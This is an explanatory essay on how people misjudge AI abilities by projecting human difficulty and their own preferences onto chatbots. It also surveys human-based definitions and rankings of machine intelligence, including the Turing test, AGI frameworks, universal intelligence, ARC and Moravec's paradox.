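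Then 911 people predicted ChatGPT's results and 222 others predicted a randomly chosen person's results, with small payments for accuracy. Each participant tried to solve ten problems and gave a prediction for each. ChatGPT's predicted success rate fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, but its actual rate hardly changed, so participants overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. The predicted success rate for people fell about twice as steeply, from 85% to 30%.

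The slope may be gentler for ChatGPT because participants projected only partially, or because they believed that machines are better at mathematics than most people. To check this, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other humans. Their predictions for humans fell by 0.35 percentage points for each point of difficulty, nearly the same as the 0.32 for ChatGPT. One would expect this if participants pictured ChatGPT as an unusually able person.

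Participants also predicted whether the agent would solve a hard problem, learned how it had done on a different problem, and predicted again. Their confidence in ChatGPT rose more after it solved a problem people find hard, and fell more after it failed one people find easy. The problem's difficulty mattered about twice as much after a success as after a failure. If that holds generally, a success on a hard problem may mislead people more than a failure on an easy one.

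These predictions are biased by the standard of experimental psychology, but Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. Users know little about how an AI system works, so how hard a task is for humans may be their best clue, and learning about each kind of task separately would take longer. A fairer test of bias is whether people stop assuming that the system finds the same tasks hard as humans do after they watch it work.

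### Deciding which tasks to delegate

Dreyfuss and Raux first modeled a firm that has some tasks that are easy for humans and some that are hard. The firm decides which tasks to give to an AI and revises its beliefs about the AI as results come in. It settles on a decision when that decision is the best one given its beliefs, and those beliefs are the ones that best fit the results the decision produces. A firm that fully projects human difficulty onto the AI can never settle on using it for only one kind of task. If the AI beats humans at the hard tasks, the firm concludes that the AI has more ability and must beat them at the easy ones too. The model also implies that such firms adopt an improving AI too late and then use it for too much.

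In the experiment, participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to either a random human or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had solved it. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then made a final decision covering ten problems of each kind. Assigning the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI was the best plan and would yield 14.4 correct answers on average. Giving everything to the AI was a fairly small mistake that would yield 13.2.

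The researchers also varied how they presented the AI. For 59 participants, they called it "Morgan", gave it a human-like logo, made its answers appear as if someone were typing them, and described it in the active voice. For 58 others, they called it a "black box" and described it in the passive voice, with no reference to a human being. More participants gave everything to the AI with Morgan (34%) than with the black box (15%), and fewer chose the best plan (55% compared with 73%). Even with Morgan, most participants chose the best plan, which full projection rules out.

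The groups were small, and an earlier sample of 309 people gave a weaker result. In that sample, fewer participants gave everything to the AI under the black-box framing, but no more of them chose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample.

The framing also lowered expectations of the AI in general, but distrust alone doesn't seem to explain the change. The difference in full adoption was still about 20 percentage points after adjustment for initial expectations. By the end, black-box participants' beliefs about the AI's success on easy problems were also unrelated to their beliefs about hard ones. A framing that discourages full adoption would still make decisions worse where an AI really is better at both kinds of task.

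Human-like wording had hardly any effect in Hou, Hao and colleagues' experiment with articles about AI. Presentation mattered more with Morgan, perhaps because Morgan had a name and a logo as well as human-like wording, and because participants were working with a particular system rather than reading about the technology.

### A parenting chatbot's strange mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches a parent's question to a prepared question whose answer people have checked, so when it makes a mistake, it typically gives a good answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, one wrong answer might explain where in the car to install the seat, and another might discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have made the first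 mistake.

The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with the chatbot Dewey. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, followed by two useless ones. Half the participants saw useless answers that were mistakes a reasonable person might make, and the other half saw stranger mistakes. Other parents had rated the two sets as equally unhelpful. The strange mistakes reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and reduced their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen the strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen the reasonable ones.

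Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey. That is about 6 people and 15, so this result is much less certain than the one for the links. It is also less clear than in the mathematics experiment that participants were wrong. Dewey was accurate overall, and all the mistakes came from the same system, but someone who has seen only five answers has some reason to worry about a program that confuses car seats with baby food. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that human-like design can backfire by encouraging people to judge a system by human standards. Dewey's design was the same for everyone, so the field experiment did not test this directly.

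### Generalising from one answer to the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines, across many more subjects, how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will get another right. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including chemistry, law and logic puzzles. They use the term "human generalization function" for the rule by which people revise their estimate after seeing an answer.

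For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change it and used more of those. People revised their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, with the program predicting a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would barely raise people's confidence in a model's ability to do chemistry, but a wrong answer would damage it. The ability model implies the same pattern.

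A more capable model can give worse results because people decide what to use it for. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user notices this and uses it only for that. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. If its user sees it solve the advanced problems and then trusts it with all three subjects equally, a third of its answers will be wrong, while the weaker model will make no mistakes.

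Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight language models. They score each question as *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*), where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, *b* is how likely the person thinks a correct answer is, and α is the weight given to the model's errors. They average these scores and scale the result to lie between 0 and 1. A person who uses the model only when at least 50% sure it will be correct has α = 1, and one who must be 99% sure has α = 99. GPT-4 had the highest score at the 50% threshold and the lowest at 99%.

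*Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), MIT's news article about the work, reports that more capable models tend to do worse in high-stakes situations. The evidence for this is thin. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored 0.379, while the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, so these results mean roughly that people would give GPT-4 a 62% chance of being right on the questions it fails, and Alpaca a 61% chance. The score also gives GPT-4 almost no credit for failing fewer questions. And the beliefs came from the program trained on the survey, not from people who had used these models. Still, the result suggests that people cannot tell in advance which questions a strong model will get wrong.

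The article also reports that participants predicted people much better than language models. This finding comes from a small side study with 585 pairs of questions, limited to high-school chemistry and logic puzzles. Participants knew that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which, so they could not have reasoned differently about the AI. The study therefore shows only that the same rules of thumb worked better for predicting people than for predicting those models.

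### Predicting an AI's choices

Many decisions that people might delegate to AI have no correct answer, such as how much to give to charity. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2026), He, Shorrer and Xia asked 300 US adults to make nine economic choices with real money at stake. Participants then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot instructed to choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10%. Participants did not know that the chatbot ran on GPT-4o.

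He and colleagues measure relative prediction accuracy as

*r* = 1 − |*P* − *Y*| / (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|)

where *X* is the average human choice, *Y* is the AI's average choice and *P* is the average prediction. The result is 1 if people predict the AI perfectly, 0 if their prediction equals the human average, and 0.5 if it lies halfway between.

In the doubled dictator game, a participant has 100 tokens and can give some to a stranger, who receives two for each one given. Participants gave 28.92 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32.61, but it gave 64.02. The prediction was 31.41 from the AI's choice and 3.69 from the participants' own, so its accuracy was *r* = 1 − 31.41/(31.41 + 3.69), or about 0.105. Accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.20 in all nine problems.

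| Problem | Human average | Prediction for the AI | GPT-4o average | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens wagered out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 31.99 | 36.48 | 11.77 | 0.154 |
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 27.27 | 31.68 | 48.94 | 0.204 |
| The same, with the gift doubled | 28.92 | 32.61 | 64.02 | 0.105 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.33 | 51.17 | 10.08 | 0.130 |
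| Guessing two-thirds of the average guess | 50.65 | 48.57 | 24.13 | 0.078 |

The formula uses distances without regard to direction, so a score above 0 does not always mean that participants partly anticipated the AI's behavior. In the wager, they expected the AI to take more risk than people do, but it took much less.

Participants may have had good reasons to stay close to the human average. They did not know which model they were predicting. When the researchers gave the same problems to three other models, the amount given away in the ordinary dictator game ranged from nothing to almost 89 tokens. A guess near the middle is sensible when models differ that much. But in the guessing game all four models chose numbers between 22 and 34, far below the average prediction of 48.57, so uncertainty about the model cannot explain every error. Participants had also read the AI's instruction to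 act for a human user. Some may have expected human-like choices because they thought the AI would try to do what its user wanted, not because they imagined it had a human-like mind.

### Projecting the average person and projecting oneself

He and colleagues distinguish anthropomorphic projection, in which people expect the AI to choose as the average person does, from self-projection, in which they expect it to choose as they do themselves. Suppose three people give away 10, 30 and 50 tokens, and an AI gives away 60. If all three predict 30, they show only anthropomorphic projection. If they predict 40, 60 and 80 respectively, they are right on average but still show self-projection, because those who give more predict that the AI will give more.

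Participants' own choices were positively related to their predictions of the AI's choices in all nine problems. In the doubled dictator game, for example, someone who gave 10 tokens more than another participant typically predicted that the AI would give about 5 tokens more. To test whether participants were just repeating their earlier answers, the researchers added a dictator game with 200 tokens that they had not played. People who had been more generous in the other dictator games also predicted more generosity from the AI in this one, while choices about risk were only weakly related to these predictions. Participants seem to have projected their generosity onto the AI rather than repeated a number they remembered.

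People also project themselves onto other people. In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead of an AI's. On average across the problems, self-projection onto the AI was 0.87 times as strong as self-projection onto people. But the average predictions were much more accurate for people. In the doubled dictator game, the new participants gave 20.66 tokens and predicted that others would give 24.52, an error of about 4 tokens, compared with 31 for predictions of GPT-4o. Self-projection adds little error to a group's average prediction when the people being predicted resemble the group.

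### How a better AI can leave a user worse off

He and colleagues also show that someone who projects can be worse off after an AI improves. Suppose a man gives a standard amount to every charity that asks, and has no time to research them. The loss from a wrong donation is the square of the error in dollars, and his standard amount has an average loss of 100. An AI could choose for him, but its donations are always $21 away from what he would want. He overestimates how similar it is to him, so he believes the error is only half as large. He expects a loss of 10.5², or about 110, from using the AI, so he keeps to his standard amount.

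The developers then reduce the AI's error to $19. He now expects a loss of 9.5², or about 90, which is less than 100, so he delegates. The real loss is 19², or 361. A user with accurate beliefs would have refused both versions, so the improvement would not have harmed them. It harms the man because it changes his decision. If the error fell below $10, delegating would be worth it and the harm would disappear.

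Self-projection can also make people with very unusual tastes better off than people with moderately unusual ones. People with very unusual tastes can see that the AI will not suit them, while those with moderately unusual tastes delegate to it by mistake. These results follow mathematically from the model, and participants in the experiment did not delegate anything.

What people actually delegate to AI also depends on more than their beliefs about ability. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how often people said they would use AI for a task with how often they did. When the task was to find another word for "enjoy", 54% used AI, although almost no one had predicted it. More than a fifth used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday. Presumably few of them doubted they could do this themselves, so correcting their beliefs about AI might not change what they delegate.

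### Experience and newer models

Rambachan and colleagues found no clear sign that using language models more helps people predict them, though Rambachan told MIT that it may. Participants who used AI at least two days a week, or who paid for it, did not predict GPT-4o more accurately than other participants. Frequent users projected themselves onto the model slightly less, but the difference could be due to chance. The data are also compatible with a reduction of 0.16 in the slope measuring this projection, which was typically about 0.4, so experience may still have a useful effect.

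People may learn little about an AI system's accuracy from ordinary use because they seldom find out how often it is right. Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment saw whether each decision succeeded or failed, yet a third of those working with Morgan delegated everything to it. Even users who see results may not judge them on their merits. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which used an image-generation task, concludes that people's evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance.

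The three main studies used ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and GPT-4o, all of which are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes and may make different ones, so the measured gaps between prediction and performance may not apply to them. He et al. expect self-projection to last longer than the other errors they found. If people with different tastes try to predict the same AI response and each leans towards their own choice, most of them will be wrong however good the response is.

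How hard people find a question can also help predict how well AI will answer it. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well language models forecast the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were more accurate on questions that people had rated as easier, and these ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own stated confidence did. On those questions, someone who expected AI to do worse where people found the questions harder would have made better predictions than someone who had learned from a black-box framing to ignore human difficulty.

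## Definitions and rankings of intelligence built on humans

Many researchers deliberately measure machine intelligence against humans, as people do informally when they judge an AI system by what humans find hard. The best-known test of machine intelligence is whether a machine can pass for a person, and most definitions of advanced AI use a human as the standard. This standard can be sensible, but it affects which machines look intelligent.

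### The Turing test

In the standard version of Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and then says which is the person. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell. Turing reasoned that we would then have no grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine.

Some philosophers object that a machine could pass the Turing test without intelligence, for instance by looking up replies in an impossibly large table. A more common objection, which Turing took seriously, is that an intelligent machine could fail it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, note that to pass, a machine must fake typing errors and hide how fast it does arithmetic. They also mention a human who failed such a test because a judge thought nobody could know that much about Shakespeare.

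Recent results support this objection. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games with students and paid online participants. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a shy 19-year-old who used slang, left out full stops and knew little about the world, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without this persona, they picked it 36% of the time. The model and its abilities were the same in both cases, so the 37-point difference came from how human it seemed.

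In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, judges asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while they made small talk in 61%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA passed for human in 23% of its games, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, in 21%. Jones and Bergen point out that simple tricks can't fully explain success, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. Even so, they conclude that the test measures "humanlikeness" and does not directly measure intelligence.

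### Human-level AI and the definition of AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has been tied to a human standard from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". "Human-level AI" is even vaguer, because it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks.

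Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing an AI system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each of ten faculties, such as perception, memory and social cognition, they would report the percentage of people the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten could be called human-level, and so could one at the 99th percentile. The framework scores only what a system accomplishes, so it would not penalise an unfamiliar method. But its ten faculties come from research on people, and the researchers expect AI systems to have cognitive processes that humans lack.

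*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive skills. The paper takes its list of skills from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built by giving many tests to many people and grouping the tests on which the same people tended to do well. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points toward a single score, and a score of 100 means AGI.

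| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A model earns no extra points on the scale for exceeding the human standard. GPT-5 got the full 10 points in mathematics, and a later model that proved new theorems would get the same score. The grouping method also relies on differences between people, so an ability that all healthy adults share, such as knowing that a hidden object still exists, would hardly show up in it, even though a machine might lack that ability.

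The total depends on adding the ten scores with equal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and multiplying the scores would fit that comparison better. GPT-5 would then get zero, because it scored zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead for this reason, and recommend reporting all ten scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues also refuse to count some workarounds as real abilities. For example, developers can make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by feeding it a huge amount of text each time it runs. The researchers object that this takes a lot of computing power and breaks down on tasks that build up material over days or weeks. That is a practical reason, and it would no longer apply if a system handled such tasks well by rereading its notes. Dismissing the method only because people remember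 differently would be anthropocentric bias.

Other definitions are much easier to meet. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, counts a system as first-stage AGI if it works effectively in a specific domain under close supervision. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that some definitions are so loose that existing systems trivially meet them. Because definitions vary this much, two people can agree on everything a system can do but disagree on whether it is AGI.

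### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without mentioning humans. (Shane Legg later co-wrote the DeepMind framework, which does the opposite.) They reviewed existing definitions and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for this is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

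Here π is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and acts on it. An environment, μ, is a situation, such as a game, that sends the agent observations and rewards. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so simple environments count most. Σ adds up the weighted rewards, and the sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

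Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist gets the full reward of 1 in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere, for a score of about 0.001. A generalist gets 0.8 and 0.5 in the two simpler environments and nothing in the complex one, for a score of about 0.116. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a basic program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

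Nobody can calculate the real score, because no procedure can find *K* for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those keep running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop, so a researcher who finds a short description can't always be sure that it is the shortest. Legg and Hutter accept this and offer a definition, which practical tests could approximate by trying an agent in a sample of environments.

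A human viewpoint can also return through the choice of programming language, or "reference machine". If the specialist's environment is chess and the language has a built-in command for chess, the description of chess might shrink from 10 bits to 1. The environment's weight would rise to 1/2, and the specialist would score 0.5 to the generalist's 0.116. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of language can change the ranking of agents, though they expect it to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the language is simple. They also suspect that humans might not score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

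### Chollet's case for a human range of tasks

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) rejects the idea of an absolute scale of intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method can therefore be good at only some range of problems, and he argues that the human range is narrower than it seems to people. People are excellent at fitting flat shapes together, worse with solid ones, and practically unable to do it in four dimensions.

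Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills over a given range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had. If two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and practise an unfamiliar game for ten hours, the one that plays better afterwards is more intelligent with respect to games of that kind. For general AI, he chooses the range of tasks that matter to humans, because it is the only one researchers can currently define and assess. He writes that a human-centred frame of reference "is not only legitimate, it is necessary".

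The theorem shows that any measure has to give some problems more weight than others. It does not refute Legg and Hutter, because it treats all problems as equally likely, while their formula favours simple ones. Chollet favours problems relevant to humans instead. His choice is reasonable for anyone who wants machines to do human work, but calling it "necessary" is too strong, since an engineer could just as well define a range of tasks in protein design. The bias comes in when people treat a score on human tasks as a measure of intelligence in general.

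Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only a basic grasp of objects, goals, numbers and geometry, which he takes to be innate in people. A system without this grasp starts at a disadvantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the further worry that ARC may measure skill at one kind of puzzle.

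### A single ladder of intelligence

Many people picture intelligence as a ladder, with insects near the bottom, then mice, chimpanzees, dull people and, at the top, Einstein. In a 2008 essay on AI risk, Yudkowsky argued that this picture exaggerates the differences among people. He called the village idiot and Einstein "nearly indistinguishable points on the scale of minds-in-general". People share almost the same brain design, so the differences between them should be small compared with the gap between people and mice. If so, an AI that improves steadily might look stupid for a long time and then pass the whole human range very quickly.

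AI has moved through the range of human ability faster in some tasks than in others. AI Impacts, a project that studies the pace of AI progress, compiled histories of this progress around 2020. The first chess programs played about as well as a human beginner, and programs took roughly another half century to become clearly superhuman. In Go, this took over 30 years. In one image-recognition contest, programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years. Progress in mathematics has also been fast. On Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored zero for both calculus and geometry in 2023, and by August 2026 OpenAI's AI had solved problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

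The histories of chess and Go are evidence against the idea that machines generally cross the human range quickly. They are weaker evidence against the claim about brains, because a chess champion differs from a beginner mainly in training. Years are also a poor measure of distance, since progress depends on how much money and computing power people put in. Calling a gap small also requires a scale with units. Universal intelligence would provide one, but nobody can compute it.

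A more basic problem for the ladder is that minds can have different strengths. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in remembering past conversations, while system B scores 60 in both. With equal weights, B leads by 60 to 55. If mathematics counts for 60% of the total, A leads by 62 to 60. The order therefore depends on which abilities the person ranking them cares about. A third system would rank above both under any weights only if it were at least as good as each of them at everything, as one with scores of 95 and 70 would be.

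A single score works better for people because their abilities tend to go together. Someone who does well on one kind of intelligence test usually does well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. Good runners tend to be good at other sports too, so it makes sense to call one person fitter than another, but much less sense to ask whether a person is fitter than a dolphin. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence mostly without referring to this research on human tests.

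AI systems may have a common factor of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies which found that many AI capabilities rise together as the computing power used in pre-training increases. This helps to rank AI systems against each other. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it is higher in any ranking. But both models scored zero for storing memories, which almost any adult can do, so no such ranking includes people.

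### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving about. He explained this observation, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Seeing and moving improved over hundreds of millions of years and now happen without conscious effort, whereas abstract reasoning evolved recently and people still find it hard. How hard a task feels to people is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

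Route-planning experiments that Chollet describes fit this explanation. People shown a small number of points on a map can quickly find a nearly shortest route through all of them. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a program that just goes to the farthest remaining point each time. The two tasks look almost the same in form, but human ancestors only had a use for short routes.

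Moravec's paradox is less certain as a general rule. People remember the cases that surprised them, such as a machine that beats a champion but can't fold a towel, and forget the many tasks that are easy or hard for both people and machines. A fair test would choose the tasks first and then measure how hard they are for each group. *SciPredict* came close to this. Its models did better on questions people found easier, which counts against the paradox, but the questions were written, and Moravec was writing about bodies and senses.

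### The jagged profile in late 2026

Researchers call an AI system's profile jagged when its strengths and weaknesses do not follow the human order of difficulty. The strengths now include research mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls "extraordinarily impressive". One problem is to find how many points are needed so that, if every pair is joined by a line in one of *k* colours, there must be three points all joined in the same colour. For two colours the answer is six. The new proof shows that the number grows faster than exponentially as colours are added. Gowers writes in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that he had not necessarily expected to see this settled in his lifetime.

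Gowers still thought that language models were not better than all humans at all parts of mathematics. If they were, he argued, their speed would already have produced far more results. *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) reports that OpenAI released more than 300 further results within two months of his argument, which weakened it somewhat. Gowers also admitted that he could not neatly explain which problems suit the models. One suggestion is that they are especially good at finding counterexamples, but they can also prove difficult statements.

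A list of solved problems doesn't show how often a model fails, so tests with questions set beforehand are useful. In one such test in June 2026, the best model correctly answered six or seven of ten research-level questions (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*), and few people could have answered any of them.

The low points are harder to document, because examples go out of date quickly. For years the standard example was ARC, whose puzzles most people could do and AI systems could not. By September 2026 models had nearly reached the maximum score on its first version, according to *PotARCin* (2026). Forrester reports that its third version went from unsolvable to solved in six months. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories is over a year old, and OpenAI has since replaced the model, so that example may also be out of date.

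As of September 2026, current models "can still make basic blunders", according to *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026). To show how this can happen, Bhatia trains a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. Each solved puzzle becomes a sentence that lists the starting position and then the tiles to move, and the model learns to predict the next symbol. There is no particular reason why the tasks that are hard for people should also be hard for a model trained this way. But Bhatia's model is tiny, so its mistakes illustrate a possible cause of such blunders and don't show which mistakes the leading models make.

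A model with a high score may also have gaps in its abilities. A person who solves an ARC puzzle can normally use the rule in other ways too, for instance to spot a wrong answer. *PotARCin* tests whether a model that has found a rule can likewise reuse it in closely related tasks. So as of late 2026, there is much better evidence of how well AI performs at its best than of which elementary tasks it fails.

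### The AI effect

When a machine masters a task that seemed to need intelligence, people often decide that the task never needed it. This is called the AI effect, and a popular summary of it is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described "a chorus of critics" who said "that's not thinking" after each success, such as a program that played good checkers.

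Chollet replies that some of these changes of mind correct a bad test. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed what chess involves in people, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Many researchers expected a machine champion to need the same abilities, but Deep Blue won without most of them. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a good general ability to learn. The same inference fails for a program built only to play chess. On this view, the people who complain about moving goalposts are the ones treating the machine as if it were human.

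This defence works when the new standard requires something the machine cannot do. Deep Blue could not play any other game, and anyone could check that. People who say that it "only calculates" do not identify anything it cannot do. Their objection is closer to the reaction Turing noticed in people who lose respect for an ability once they learn how it works.

ARC is a harder case, because its designers have released new versions as machines solved the old ones. In their favour, Chollet published his definition in 2019, before the machines succeeded, and it always required more than accuracy. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. But that figure comes from an analysis of cost, while Chollet's main definition concerns how much a system learns from limited experience. Legg and Hutter would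 not count how much computation a system uses. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

The same question now arises about mathematics. Frank calls the recent results an achievement, "full stop", but points out that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. That is reason to be cautious about claims that AI will soon "solve physics", since much of the work in physics may be finding the right question. But human mathematicians also get most of their problems, and nearly all of their background, from other people, so this help is a poor reason to deny that the proofs took intelligence.

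## How to compare human and machine abilities fairly

A test score shows how a test-taker did on one set of tasks under one set of conditions. People usually want to know more than that, such as whether a chatbot that passed a medical exam could help a patient. Inferring this from the score requires assumptions about the test-taker. Examiners seldom have to think about these assumptions because their test-takers are all human.

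### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists use "competence" for an underlying ability and "performance" for how well it shows in a particular test. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965 for speakers of a language, who know its grammar but still make slips when tired or distracted. Performance can overstate competence, as when a student cheats, or understate it, as when a student panics. For machines, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions.

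Failing a test is weaker evidence that an ability is missing when test-takers who have the ability often fail too. Suppose half of the people and half of the machines taking a test have the ability it measures, and those without it fail 90% of the time. If competent people fail only 5% of the time, a person who fails has about a 5% chance of having the ability (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90)). If something about the test makes competent machines fail 60% of the time, a machine that fails still has a 40% chance of having it (0.60 / (0.60 + 0.90)).

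Some linguists have used the distinction between competence and performance to dismiss language models as mere imitators of performance. Millière (2024) calls this premature in *Language Models as Models of Language*, because carefully controlled experiments may reveal something about competence.

### Obstacles that hide an ability

Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that a failure always means the ability is missing "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks incidental obstacles. In one study they discuss, Hu and Frank tested whether language models are sensitive to the difference between "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". One method was to show a model both sentences and ask which was better. The other was to check which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Models often did better with the second method. Answering questions about grammar is a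 separate skill from following it, and many people speak correctly but can't state the rules.

A model may also fail because it has too little computation. One experimental model refines its answer internally over repeated steps. Researchers gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but had to get larger jars because the "____ were too big". With nothing changed but the number of steps, the model favoured "jars" after a few steps and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

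Blaming failures on hidden obstacles can excuse too much, as a dispute about analogies shows. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which the models did badly without a programming tool. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet.

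Whether counting is an obstacle here or part of the ability depends on how we define reasoning by analogy, and someone defending a model could call any part of a task it fails an obstacle. Researchers can test this defence by removing the supposed obstacle and leaving the rest of the task unchanged. If a model still fails when it has a counting tool, an inability to count doesn't explain the failure.

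### Unfamiliar methods and idealised humans

Millière and Rathkopf's second error, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss an ability because the system does not exercise it as a person would, as with the program that adds by an unfamiliar method. They also warn against making biology part of an ability's definition, because no experiment could then show that a computer has the ability. But an objection to a system's method is fair if it predicts where the system will fail.

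In 2013, the philosopher Cameron Buckner named a related error "anthropofabulation". It combines a human-centred definition of an ability with an exaggerated view of how well humans perform. For example, someone might say that a chimpanzee or a chatbot can't really reason because irrelevant details sway its choices, even though such details sway people's choices too.

The remedy is to give real people the same test as the machine. On the school mathematics problems that Dreyfuss and Raux used, the average person did worse than ChatGPT, though one might expect adults to get nearly every such problem right. Evaluators often skip this step. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI benchmarks in which eight of the nine safety benchmarks had no human baseline.

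### The same dispute about animals

Researchers who study animals have argued about these errors for more than a century. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed what is now called Morgan's canon, a rule against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. The case of Clever Hans, a horse, soon supported this rule. Hans seemed to answer arithmetic problems by stamping a hoof, but he was responding to cues his trainer gave unknowingly.

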